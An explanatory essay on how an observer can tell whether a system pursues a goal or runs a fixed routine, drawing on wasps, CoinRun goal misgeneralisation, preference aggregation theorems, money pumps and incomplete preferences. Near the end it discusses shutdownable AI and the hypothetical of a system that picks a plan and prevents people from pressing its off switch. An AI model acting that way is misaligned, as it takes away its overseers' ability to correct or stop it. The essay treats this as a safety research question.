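Digger wasps can be flexible in other parts of the same job. The ethologist Baerends and his wife built a plaster nest that let them change how many caterpillars were inside. A wasp adjusted how much food it brought according to what it had found on its inspection, even a day later. Teschner watched another wasp whose caterpillar kept sliding down a sandy slope before the wasp could turn and grab it. After six failures, the wasp seized the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the nest and used its legs to slow the caterpillar's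 slide while turning round. Whether a wasp is "sphexish" may therefore be too broad a question, since the answer can differ from one step of its behaviour to the next.

### Executing adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) draw a related contrast in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, where they describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, and fitness is, roughly, success in passing on genes. Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation, because it works only through traits that were useful in the past.

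LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste to illustrate the difference. If taste buds aimed at fitness, people who had eaten too many calories and too few vitamins would start finding lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the website Read the Sequences explains that this doesn't happen because taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate.

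One can object that executing and maximising are not alternatives. A chess computer only executes instructions, but that is how it tries to win. It is a good objection, because finding a program is not enough to show that there is no goal. We also have to ask what the program does when circumstances change. A good chess program responds to an unexpected move with a new plan, while taste buds go on favouring sugar even when it does harm. The contrast also does not show that people have no goals. A woman who loves cheeseburgers can order the lettuce because she wants to stay healthy, even if she has no interest in her reproductive fitness.

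### Four interventions

To tell a goal from a routine, an observer can name the outcome the system supposedly pursues and a routine that would explain the same behaviour, then create a situation in which the two would lead to different actions. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Intervention | A system pursuing the goal | A fixed routine | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | Tries another way to the same outcome | Repeats the blocked action | Fires through the hologram and never at the projector |
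| Falsify the cue | Stops relying on the cue once it can tell that it is false | Follows the cue | Shoots yellow objects when the lens is on |
| Supply a new means | Uses it if it works better | Ignores it | Rolls past a switch that would turn the projector off |
| Bring the outcome about in advance | Stops, because there is nothing left to do | Acts anyway if the cue is still there | Does not fire in a room cleared of blue |

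Alexander's story includes the hologram and the lens, and the other two results follow from the robot's program. In the cleared room, the robot acts as a blue-minimiser would, but only because the observer removed its cue to fire when he removed the blue objects. To tell the routine from the goal, he can leave the lens on and put a few yellow objects in the room. The robot will then fire, even though there is still no blue to destroy.

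This intervention can lead an observer who has guessed the wrong goal to mistake a pursued goal for a fixed routine. In Fabre's test, the wasp has just inspected the burrow, so the outcome seems to have been brought about in advance and a second visit seems unnecessary. But if the wasp goes in to turn round, the earlier visit doesn't help, and going in again is sensible.

A system pursuing a goal will also fail if it has no chance to discover the change. A person who didn't know about the lens would shoot yellow objects too. So the observer should repeat each test, let the system see the results, and use changes that the designer is unlikely to have foreseen. A designer could add the rule "if you see a projector, shoot it", and the robot would then pass the hologram test without being any closer to having a goal.

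### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of the right size can stop the water in a pipe, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

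Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right over ice. It ends up on the side it heads for with probability p, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

P = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, heading right succeeds with probability 0.70 and heading left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the probabilities swap and the mouse should head left.

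Changing the ice is a harder test than moving the cheese. If the cheese is still usually on the right (q = 0.9) but p drops to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the opposite way from where it heads, so it should head left to reach the cheese. A mouse with the fixed rule "head for the side where the cheese usually is" would adapt when the cheese moved but not when the ice changed. The mouse needs many trials to learn about either change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes a system can learn about before it settles on a policy from changes that come too late.

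They see two advantages over comparing descriptions, as *Agents and Devices* does. Comparing descriptions reveals little when the behaviour is a single choice between left and right, because the description is already as short as it can be. The comparison is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident.

By the new definition, the robot is not an agent, and neither is a thermostat, which would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about such a change would have built a different device, so Kenton and colleagues count the device together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and usually not an agent, but the training process would have produced a different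 policy in a different environment.

Stuart Armstrong, who made the argument about planners and rewards with Mindermann, answers Alexander by appealing to the robot's history. Suppose someone trained the robot by rewarding it for blasting blue objects. Its makers would then seem to have designed it, imperfectly, to minimise blue, and firing at the hologram would be a defect. Armstrong imagines an improved robot that notices that most of the blue cells it destroys are cancerous, suspects that it was meant to kill cancer, and asks its programmers. He adds that a robot wouldn't start doing this by itself, so somebody would have to design it to do so.

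Armstrong and Alexander are partly answering different questions. The robot's history helps an engineer decide what counts as a fault and how to repair it, but it doesn't help predict what the robot will do in the room with the hologram. An observer can predict that correctly from the robot's program, but would get it wrong by assuming that its goal is to minimise blue.

### People fail these tests too

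A stronger objection to the procedure is that people's pursuit of goals also breaks down in unusual conditions. If a single failure showed that a system had no goal, hardly any person would have one. Kenton and colleagues themselves remark that people may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others". Dennett took seriously the worry that we are all sphexish, only less obviously than the wasp.

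It is better to ask how much circumstances can change before a goal stops predicting behaviour. A friend could test whether the woman with no cake at home keeps her cupboard empty for a purpose by leaving a cake in it. If she is guarding against temptation, we would expect her to give the cake away. If she just has a habit of walking past the cake shelf in the shop, that habit gives her no reason to get rid of a cake she didn't buy.

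A goal combined with a false belief can also look exactly like a routine. In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai replaces Alexander's robot with one that chooses actions for their expected results. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, wants fewer blue ones, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. This robot has a goal of a sort, but it also fires at the hologram for ever because it can't learn that its prediction is wrong. So the interventions show whether a system can correct what it does when its actions stop bringing about a goal, not whether the goal is written somewhere inside it.

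The observer also has to decide which interventions count. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices like this, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which variables to put in a causal model. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of the system. That is a consequence of the view, not an argument against it, and a defender could accept it. The reply to Rajcic and Søgaard also applies here. Two people may disagree about whether the lens is a fair test, but both can see that the robot shoots yellow objects when the lens is on.

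### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained AI agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

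The agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall passable, and the agent went through all 114 times it got there. Neither the part of the program that chooses moves nor the part that estimates future reward had learned to follow the coin. The reward estimates were highest just before the wall.

Later work supports the view that the agent was not trying to reach the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50 per cent. The standard agent sometimes jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A modified agent got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels and turned back for it in the same situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*,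 let an agent ask for help when it was uncertain. It asked most often at the far wall and rarely when it came across the coin partway through a level. Their further tests suggest that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

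In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show mathematically why this variety matters. If the right and wrong goals call for different actions in only one training level in a hundred, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 per cent of the highest possible average reward. Training that stops slightly short of the best score may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. They instead favour training that seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In their experiments, this worked better than standard training but did not always produce the right goal. An observer can likewise test a system in situations where the goals he is considering would lead to the most different behaviour.

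Whether the CoinRun agent pursued a goal depends on which outcome we ask about. It did not adapt when the coin moved, but the goal "get as far right as possible" predicts its behaviour in levels it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues also applied the calculation from *Agents and Devices* to policies in a simpler grid world. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old position, but only 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. Kenton and colleagues' definition would generally not count either policy as an agent after training.

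Behaviour in new situations can be orderly even when training did not specify it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach either one object or two different objects in succession, then offered them pairs of objects, some of them new. They scored each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate them. Agents often still valued what they had learned to value in the first stage of training after completing the second.

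How an agent ranks features such as shape and colour is hard to guess from the training task alone. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely on an object's shape more than its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It relied on colour, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time.

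## Working out whether competing processes add up to one objective

The maze agent's responses to colour and shape conflicted when it had to choose between the yellow gem and the red line. A system like this can still have a single objective if an observer can combine what its sub-processes favour into one utility function. That depends on how the system selects an action when its sub-processes conflict. It might use a weighted sum, a vote, a veto or weights that shift.

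### Fixed weights

Suppose two sub-processes affect what a woman eats after dinner. One favours whatever tastes good and the other favours staying slim. Each assigns a value to eating cake, eating fruit and eating nothing, and she takes the option with the highest weighted average.

| | Taste | Slimness | Equal weights | 0.7 on taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Fruit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
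| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

With equal weights she chooses fruit, which neither process ranks first. With a weight of 0.7 on taste she chooses cake. If w is the weight on taste, cake scores 10w, fruit scores 6 and choosing nothing scores 10(1 − w), so fruit wins when w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

For any fixed w, the weighted average is itself a utility function, so her choices will pass every test of consistency. Someone who sees only what she eats has no reason to suspect two processes. If she always takes the fruit, he will conclude that she likes fruit best.

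In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the only possibility. He was writing about a society and its members, but the proof works equally well for a person and her sub-processes. It concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. The first condition is that each process, and the woman as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The second is that if every process is indifferent between two lotteries, so is she. Her utility function must then have the form

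U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + a constant.

If she also prefers one lottery to another whenever every process does, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The example shows why. Cake scores (10, 0) for taste and slimness and having nothing scores (0, 10), so a coin toss between them has expected values of (5, 5), halfway between the two. By the second condition, her score for any lottery depends only on this pair of expected values. Because she ranks lotteries by expected utility, her score for the coin toss must also lie halfway between her scores for cake and for having nothing. Her score for any other mixture is likewise the probability-weighted average of her scores for its outcomes, and only a weighted sum of taste and slimness, plus a constant, preserves averages in this way.

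Harsanyi's theorem shows what the overall objective looks like if competing processes add up to a single objective. It can't be used to prove that they do, because it assumes that the whole already has a utility function. It also doesn't determine the weight of each process. Doubling all the taste values would leave the taste process favouring the same things, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has put both processes on a common scale.

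The theorem also assumes that the processes agree about probabilities. Suppose the woman can stay at home and have fruit, or go to a party where she will eat cake if there is any and otherwise eat nothing. The taste process puts the chance of cake at 0.9 and the slimness process puts it at 0.1. Each values the party at 9 in expectation and fruit at 6, so both favour going, but only because their estimates of the chance of cake differ. With equal weights, the party is worth 5 whether or not there is cake, so no single estimate could make it better than fruit.

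### Majority vote

Suppose a system has three processes and prefers one option to another if at least two of them do. The first process ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. The system then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No single ranking fits these preferences, although each process has a consistent ranking of its own.

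The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. He considered rules that start from the rankings of several voters, or processes, and must produce one consistent ranking of three or more options, whatever the voters' rankings are. No such rule can meet all of these requirements:

- If every process ranks x above y, so does the whole.
- How the whole ranks x and y depends only on how the processes rank those two.
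- No single process always gets its way.

A weighted sum avoids the problem because it uses the sizes of the values, not just their rankings. With equal weights, raising the taste value of cake from 10 to 13 would put cake ahead of fruit, 6.5 to 6, even though neither process's ranking would change.

Kenneth May, a mathematician, looked for such cycles in individual people. In his experiment, published in 1954, 62 students compared three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Intelligence, looks and wealth rank the three in the same pattern as the processes above, so a student who always chose the partner with two advantages out of three would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the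 first. Seventeen of the students did. The other 45 gave consistent answers, so most people apparently did not decide by counting advantages.

Votes do not always produce cycles. If the options lie along a line, and each process likes options less the further they are from its favourite, majority voting among an odd number of processes gives a consistent ranking. Cake, fruit and nothing lie along such a line, from most calories to fewest. If the woman had a third process that favoured fruit, fruit would beat both cake and nothing by two votes to one. So an observer who finds no cycle can't rule out that the processes are voting.

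### Vetoes

A system might instead change course only when every process favours the change. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as an example. John and David have to share a pizza but value the toppings differently.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. If they have mushroom, they will accept pepperoni. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom or anchovy and the only pizza on offer is anchovy, they end the evening with the kind they started with.

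The pair has incomplete preferences, because some toppings are unranked without being equally good. If we treated unranked toppings as ties, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then also be tied, but both men prefer pepperoni.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes how to tell a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Suppose a man has to choose between two pots that each contain ten dollars. If we add a dollar to one pot, he takes that one, so he was indifferent before. Now suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not help her decide, and if it doesn't, she has a gap in her preferences.

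Decision theorists usually represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and say that an agent prefers x to y when every function ranks x above y. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) gives the example of a consumer who is happy to receive an extra apple and an extra orange, but has no preference about whether to trade two oranges for four apples. If each function belongs to a sub-process, this requirement of unanimity is the veto rule.

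Taste and slimness rank cake, fruit and nothing in opposite orders, so under a veto rule no change would have the support of both, and the woman would keep whatever she already had. This is close to how she behaves. She doesn't go and get cake when there is none at home, but she eats the slice in front of her. The rule can explain this only if a slice counts as hers once it is on her plate. A host could test this by leaving the slice in the middle of the table. The veto rule implies that she won't take it.

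### Weights that shift

Hunger might change how much taste counts. Suppose taste has a weight of 0.7 when the woman is hungry and 0.3 when she is full. When she is hungry, cake scores 7 and eating nothing scores 3. When she is full, the scores swap, so no fixed ranking of the two options fits both occasions.

One objective returns if the observer writes her hunger into the outcomes, so that "cake while hungry" and "cake while full" are different things. If h is her hunger, a single function then covers all her choices:

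u(x, h) = w(h) × taste(x) + [1 − w(h)] × slimness(x).

The observer learns something from the function if he can measure her hunger independently of her choices, for instance by asking when she last ate. He can then predict that she will refuse cake after a large lunch, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. If his only evidence that she was hungry is that she ate the cake, he has merely relabelled her choices, as he would by treating the same option as a different one on every menu.

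Her arrangements for the next day are a harder test. Suppose she orders tomorrow's lunch on a full stomach, knowing she will be hungry when it arrives. The function above assigns 7 to cake while hungry and 3 to nothing while hungry, so she should order the cake. If she doesn't, but would still eat a slice that turned up tomorrow, her ranking of the same two outcomes reverses overnight. The observer could restore a single function by also including in each outcome how hungry she was when she ordered. But that state will have passed by lunchtime, and it is hard to see why it should make tomorrow's cake a different outcome.

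### Money pumps

The choices of a system that lacks a single objective are hard to describe. A money pump is an argument that some such systems also do badly by their own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean lets him exchange each contract for the one he prefers, for $20 each time. After three exchanges he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

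He can avoid this if he knows what the dean is planning. If he accepted the associate contract, he would then pay to exchange it for the full professorship and end up where he started, with less money. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he stops after the first exchange.

Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers. The dean first asks the academic for a small payment to leave him alone with his full professorship. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate contract, and if he refuses that too, the assistant one. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept the assistant contract, because he prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the associate contract would therefore leave him with the assistant one, which he likes less, so he would accept the associate contract. Refusing to pay would then leave him with the associate contract, and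 he prefers the full professorship to that even after a small payment. He therefore pays, although he could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The academic could also escape the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes ways to carry it out that prevent money pumps without impractical amounts of calculation. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because he thinks the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen. On that view, an academic who has turned down two offers has no reason to turn down the third, which he prefers to what he has.

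If Gustafsson is right, a majority vote that produces a cycle can be exploited. The veto rule can't be exploited in this way, because John and David accept only swaps that make both of them better off, so no series of swaps can leave them with the pizza they started with and less money.

### Must a system that nobody can exploit have one objective?

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that a market of traders who each maximise a utility function need not maximise one itself, because the trades it will accept depend on how it reached its present state. Wentworth and Lorell recount that he had begun by wondering what utility function the world's financial markets have, since markets are very hard to exploit, which suggests that they should have one. He concluded that any system with incomplete preferences can be treated as a committee whose members each have a veto, provided that nobody can exploit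 the system.

The AI researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that such a committee wastes opportunities. Suppose John and David have pizza on sixty evenings. On fifteen of them they start with mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, and on the other forty-five they start with anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they never swap. David's total value is then 150 (15 × 1 + 45 × 3) and John's is 75 (15 × 2 + 45 × 1).

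If both gave up their vetoes, David's total would fall to 135, so he wouldn't agree. But they can sign a contract under which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, anchovy then replaces mushroom on fifteen evenings and pepperoni replaces anchovy on fifteen, so they eat pepperoni fifteen more times and mushroom fifteen fewer. David's expected total rises to 165 and John's to 90.

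Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no three options fit this pattern, any options the system can't rank can safely be treated as ties, and the system has a utility function. They therefore expect systems with incomplete preferences to complete them.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The two men plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also have to agree about how often each swap will come up, or there may be no probability that suits both. Applying the argument to sub-processes inside one person is harder still, because contracts need enforcement, and nothing would hold appetite to an agreement to give up its veto. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or natural selection could instead complete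 the preferences in advance, which seems more promising for minds.

The dispute matters to AI researchers because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with incomplete preferences. He hopes that a system lacking certain preferences would let people switch it off. If such systems tend to acquire the missing preferences, the proposal may fail.

Thornley denies that any theorem shows an agent must either have a utility function or be open to exploitation. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. That theorem isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on further assumptions that may be false. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

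A money pump against incomplete preferences might work like this. The woman with the egg can't rank it against the album, and still can't if the egg has a small scratch. A dealer offers her the album for the egg, and then the scratched egg for the album. Her preferences allow both trades, and if she makes both she ends up with a worse egg than she started with. But they don't require her to accept either one. As Gustafsson acknowledges, she might keep the album, in which case the dealer has only swapped it for the egg.

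Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the perfect egg, she can't take the scratched one. The rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as she knows which trades are coming and her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z). Suppose she has given up A and must choose between B and C, and B is worse than A. The rule requires her to take C, which would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and she would have kept A because she would have foreseen that both later options were worse.

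The rule prevents losses but not missed gains. If John and David have mushroom, and accepting anchovy is the only way to get an offer of pepperoni later, the rule still allows them to refuse the anchovy. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) solves this problem. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option that is worse than some other, then any option exactly as good as one it has discarded. Petersen applies a refined version to whole plans. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worse for both men than going through anchovy to pepperoni, so they discard that plan and get the pepperoni without a contract. Petersen proves that agents who choose this way neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains, even when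 they are uncertain what will happen.

Wentworth replied that this is another way of completing the agent's preferences. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favoured that plan. This is because, if John and David may choose at random between plans, any plan that no other plan beats for both of them also maximises some weighted sum of their values. An observer who sees them carry out one such plan can therefore always find weights that fit, as with taste and slimness.

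Petersen answers by distinguishing what the agent does from what it had to do. A mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards one of them at random. After a few steps, we can tell which one it will reach, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one all along. Wentworth thinks the distinction doesn't help make an AI system safe to switch off. A system that has picked a plan in which nobody presses the off switch might then prevent people from pressing it.

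The disagreement is partly about how much of the agent's behaviour an observer gets to see. In one run of choices, an agent with gaps in its preferences can look the same as an agent with a single objective. The observer can tell them apart by restarting the agent from the same position several times, or by adding a dollar to one option and seeing whether the agent then consistently chooses that option. Petersen also shows that some gaps remain even if the agent keeps discovering new options. If its preferences are transitive and its options fall into groups that it cannot compare with one another, there will always be some pairs between which it chooses arbitrarily. So showing that nobody can exploit a system is not enough to show that it has one objective.

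### Conflicts that disappear on inspection

Sometimes a description mentions two motives when one ranking would do. Kalai and colleagues describe two procedures that sound almost identical. In the first, a man takes the most moral option unless it would cost him too much, in which case he does whatever suits him best. If he can either keep all his money or give away a tenth of it, he gives the tenth, because he can afford to. If he can also give away everything, that becomes the most moral option. It would ruin him, so he does what suits him best and keeps all his money. Adding an option he doesn't take has changed his choice between the other two, which couldn't happen if he were following a single ranking.

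In the "twin" procedure, he does the most moral thing he can if it is moral enough, and otherwise does what suits him best. Suppose giving a tenth of his money is moral enough. He then gives everything if he can, and a tenth if he can't. If he can only choose between keeping all his money and giving away a single coin, neither is moral enough, so he keeps his money. These choices all fit one ranking, from best to worst: everything, a tenth, nothing, a coin. If u is how moral an option is, u* is the threshold and v is how well the option suits him, he ranks options by the larger of u and u*, and breaks ties by v.

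The second procedure reduces to one ranking because whether an option is moral enough doesn't depend on the other options available. In the first procedure, a single ruinous option makes the agent choose entirely by self-interest, even when an affordable moral option is available.

Economists have also built models in which a person consists of two selves. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) identifies the first as Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model, which has a "planner" who cares about the person's whole life and a "doer" who cares only about the present. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006), a patient long-run self can restrain an impulsive short-run self, but doing so reduces utility. Since the long-run self can foresee what the short-run self will do and how much utility would be lost by preventing it, the game has the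 same solution as a decision problem in which a single agent maximises long-run value minus the utility lost through self-control.

A simplified version, with the values from the table of foods, explains why the woman keeps no cake at home. Each option's score is its long-run value, taken here to be its slimness value, minus a penalty for self-control. The penalty is 1.2 for each unit of taste she gives up compared with the tastiest thing on the menu. If she has a slice in front of her, eating it scores 0 and leaving it scores 10 − 1.2 × 10 = −2, so she eats it. If there is no cake, eating nothing takes no self-control and scores 10. When she orders lunch the day before, she is choosing between a menu with cake, worth 0, and a menu without it, worth 10, so she leaves out the cake.

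One fixed objective, applied to a food together with the menu it came from, therefore covers both the order and the slice, which the function based on hunger could not do. This is more than relabelling because the same few numbers cover every menu, without a separate entry for each, and can be used to predict her choices. If a host offers her fruit as well as cake, fruit scores 6 − 1.2 × 4 = 1.2, so she should take the fruit. If she is distracted and the cost of self-control rises to 2, fruit scores −2 and she should take the cake. Fudenberg and Levine's model similarly explains experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when they had more on their minds.

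In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), Fudenberg and Levine point out a flaw in their earlier model. The cost of self-control in each period did not depend on how much the person had exerted recently, so the model treated two decisions made together differently from the same two made a moment apart. For example, if the cost is the square of the pleasure given up, resisting two temptations of 3 at once costs 36, while resisting one just after the other costs 18. Their revised model removes this difference.

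Some models with two selves don't reduce to one objective. Embrey describes some in which the impulsive self takes over with a certain probability, and the person acts without considering the consequences. He distinguishes this from caring too little about the future, which still involves weighing it. A friend could test for the difference by offering the woman a hundred euros to leave her slice. If she is weighing the cake against the effort of resisting it, a large enough sum should always stop her, but if the impulse sometimes takes over before she weighs anything, she will occasionally eat the cake anyway.

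## Choosing between one goal and several

When no single ranking fits someone's choices, an observer can try two or more rankings, each of which applies on some occasions. If he sets no limit on their number, he will always find a fit, because he can give every menu its own ranking. He therefore needs a way to tell whether an extra ranking explains anything, and whether it stands for an extra goal.

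### Counting rankings

Kalai and colleagues suggest finding the smallest number of rankings that can explain an agent's choices. The option the agent chooses from each menu must be the best one on that menu according to at least one of the rankings. If one ranking is enough, the agent is rational in the economist's usual sense. Explanations that need more rankings are worth less.

Luce and Raiffa describe a restaurant customer who switches from fish to steak when he hears that there are frog's legs. Explaining his choices takes two rankings of the dishes. If there are only three dishes and he never orders the frog's legs, the ranking "fish, steak, frog's legs" fits all his choices when the kitchen has no frog's legs, and "steak, fish, frog's legs" fits them when it does.

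But the customer doesn't have two goals, since he only infers something about the cook from the frog's legs. Kalai and colleagues themselves liken the occasions when each ranking applies to different states of the world.

With three dishes, two rankings can also explain any choices, even those of a customer who orders at random. More generally, N − 1 rankings can explain any choices among N options. Let b be an option that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. When the agent chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. When the agent chooses b, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option explains the choice because b is the best of what is left.

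A low number of rankings is stronger evidence that choices aren't haphazard when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible patterns of choice that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. Their proof implies that with twenty options, fewer than two patterns in a thousand need fewer than nineteen rankings. If the customer chose from twenty dishes and his choices still fitted two rankings, they would be very unlikely to be haphazard.

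### When the count misleads

A low count is a sign of order, but the rankings may have nothing to do with how the agent chooses. Take Sen's tea-party guest, who always picks the second-largest slice of cake. If there are four slices, numbered from 1 for the largest to 4 for the smallest, these two rankings account for everything he does:

- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 3, 4, 1, 2

From slices 1, 3 and 4, for instance, he takes slice 3, which is best on the second ranking. From slices 3 and 4 he takes slice 4, which is better on the first. Neither ranking resembles anything a guest might want. Kalai and colleagues prove that the fewest rankings that can explain this rule for N slices is log₂ N, rounded up. The guest therefore needs three rankings for eight slices and ten for a thousand, even though he follows the same simple rule however many slices there are.

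The count of rankings can also be far too high. A voter might place all the candidates on a line from left to right and always vote for the one in the middle. With 400 candidates, explaining these votes takes more than 280 rankings, not far from the maximum of 399. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation would have the voter always balancing just two opposed considerations, one pulling left and one pulling right. Their method can't find this explanation because it applies only one ranking to each menu. For the same reason, it is badly suited to an agent whose sub-processes all act at once.

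In a third example, a recruiting officer has one ranking of all job candidates and picks the best person from whichever field has the most applicants. If there are five fields, with at least two possible candidates in each, the count is five, although the officer uses only one ranking of people.

So the smallest set of rankings that fits someone's choices may not be the mechanism that produced them, and Kalai and colleagues recommend their method mainly for cases in which nothing is known about the context. They add that the account of the dinner is convincing partly because it is so easy to say when each ranking applies. It is useful to require the same of an account of the woman who keeps no cake at home. One ranking fits the choices she makes a day ahead, and another fits those she makes with the slice in front of her. That boundary is simple, and an observer can check it on menus he hasn't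 seen yet.

### Adding selves

Many theories in economics and psychology hold that several selves combine to produce each choice. In *Reason-based choice*, for example, a person's selves bargain with one another. De Clippel and Eliaz use this model to explain the compromise effect, which is people's tendency to choose an option that lies between two others.

The values for taste and slimness used earlier (10 and 0 for cake, 6 and 6 for fruit, 0 and 10 for eating nothing) can produce a compromise effect. Suppose the scores are rescaled for each menu so that the best option for taste gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and likewise for slimness, and that taste has a weight of 0.55 and slimness 0.45. If the menu is cake or fruit, cake wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If eating nothing is also possible, fruit is no longer the worst option for taste or the best for slimness, so its taste score rises from 0 to 0.6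 and its slimness score falls from 1 to 0.6. Its total is then 0.6, against 0.55 for cake and 0.45 for nothing, so the woman switches to fruit. Two selves and one fixed rule explain both choices, which no single ranking of the options can do.

A theory that explains a person's choices by combining the preferences of several selves typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that this holds even if a researcher knows exactly how the preferences combine. They count the person's "mistakes", cases where removing an unchosen option changes the choice. The number of selves needed to explain the person's behaviour grows at most in proportion to the number of mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), puts the limit at five selves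 per mistake in almost all cases, provided that the rule for combining preferences doesn't depend on the scale of the selves' utilities.

The result concerns rules that, like the one in the example, depend on the other options on the menu. A sum with fixed weights always yields a single ranking, however many selves it combines, so one contradiction is enough to refute it.

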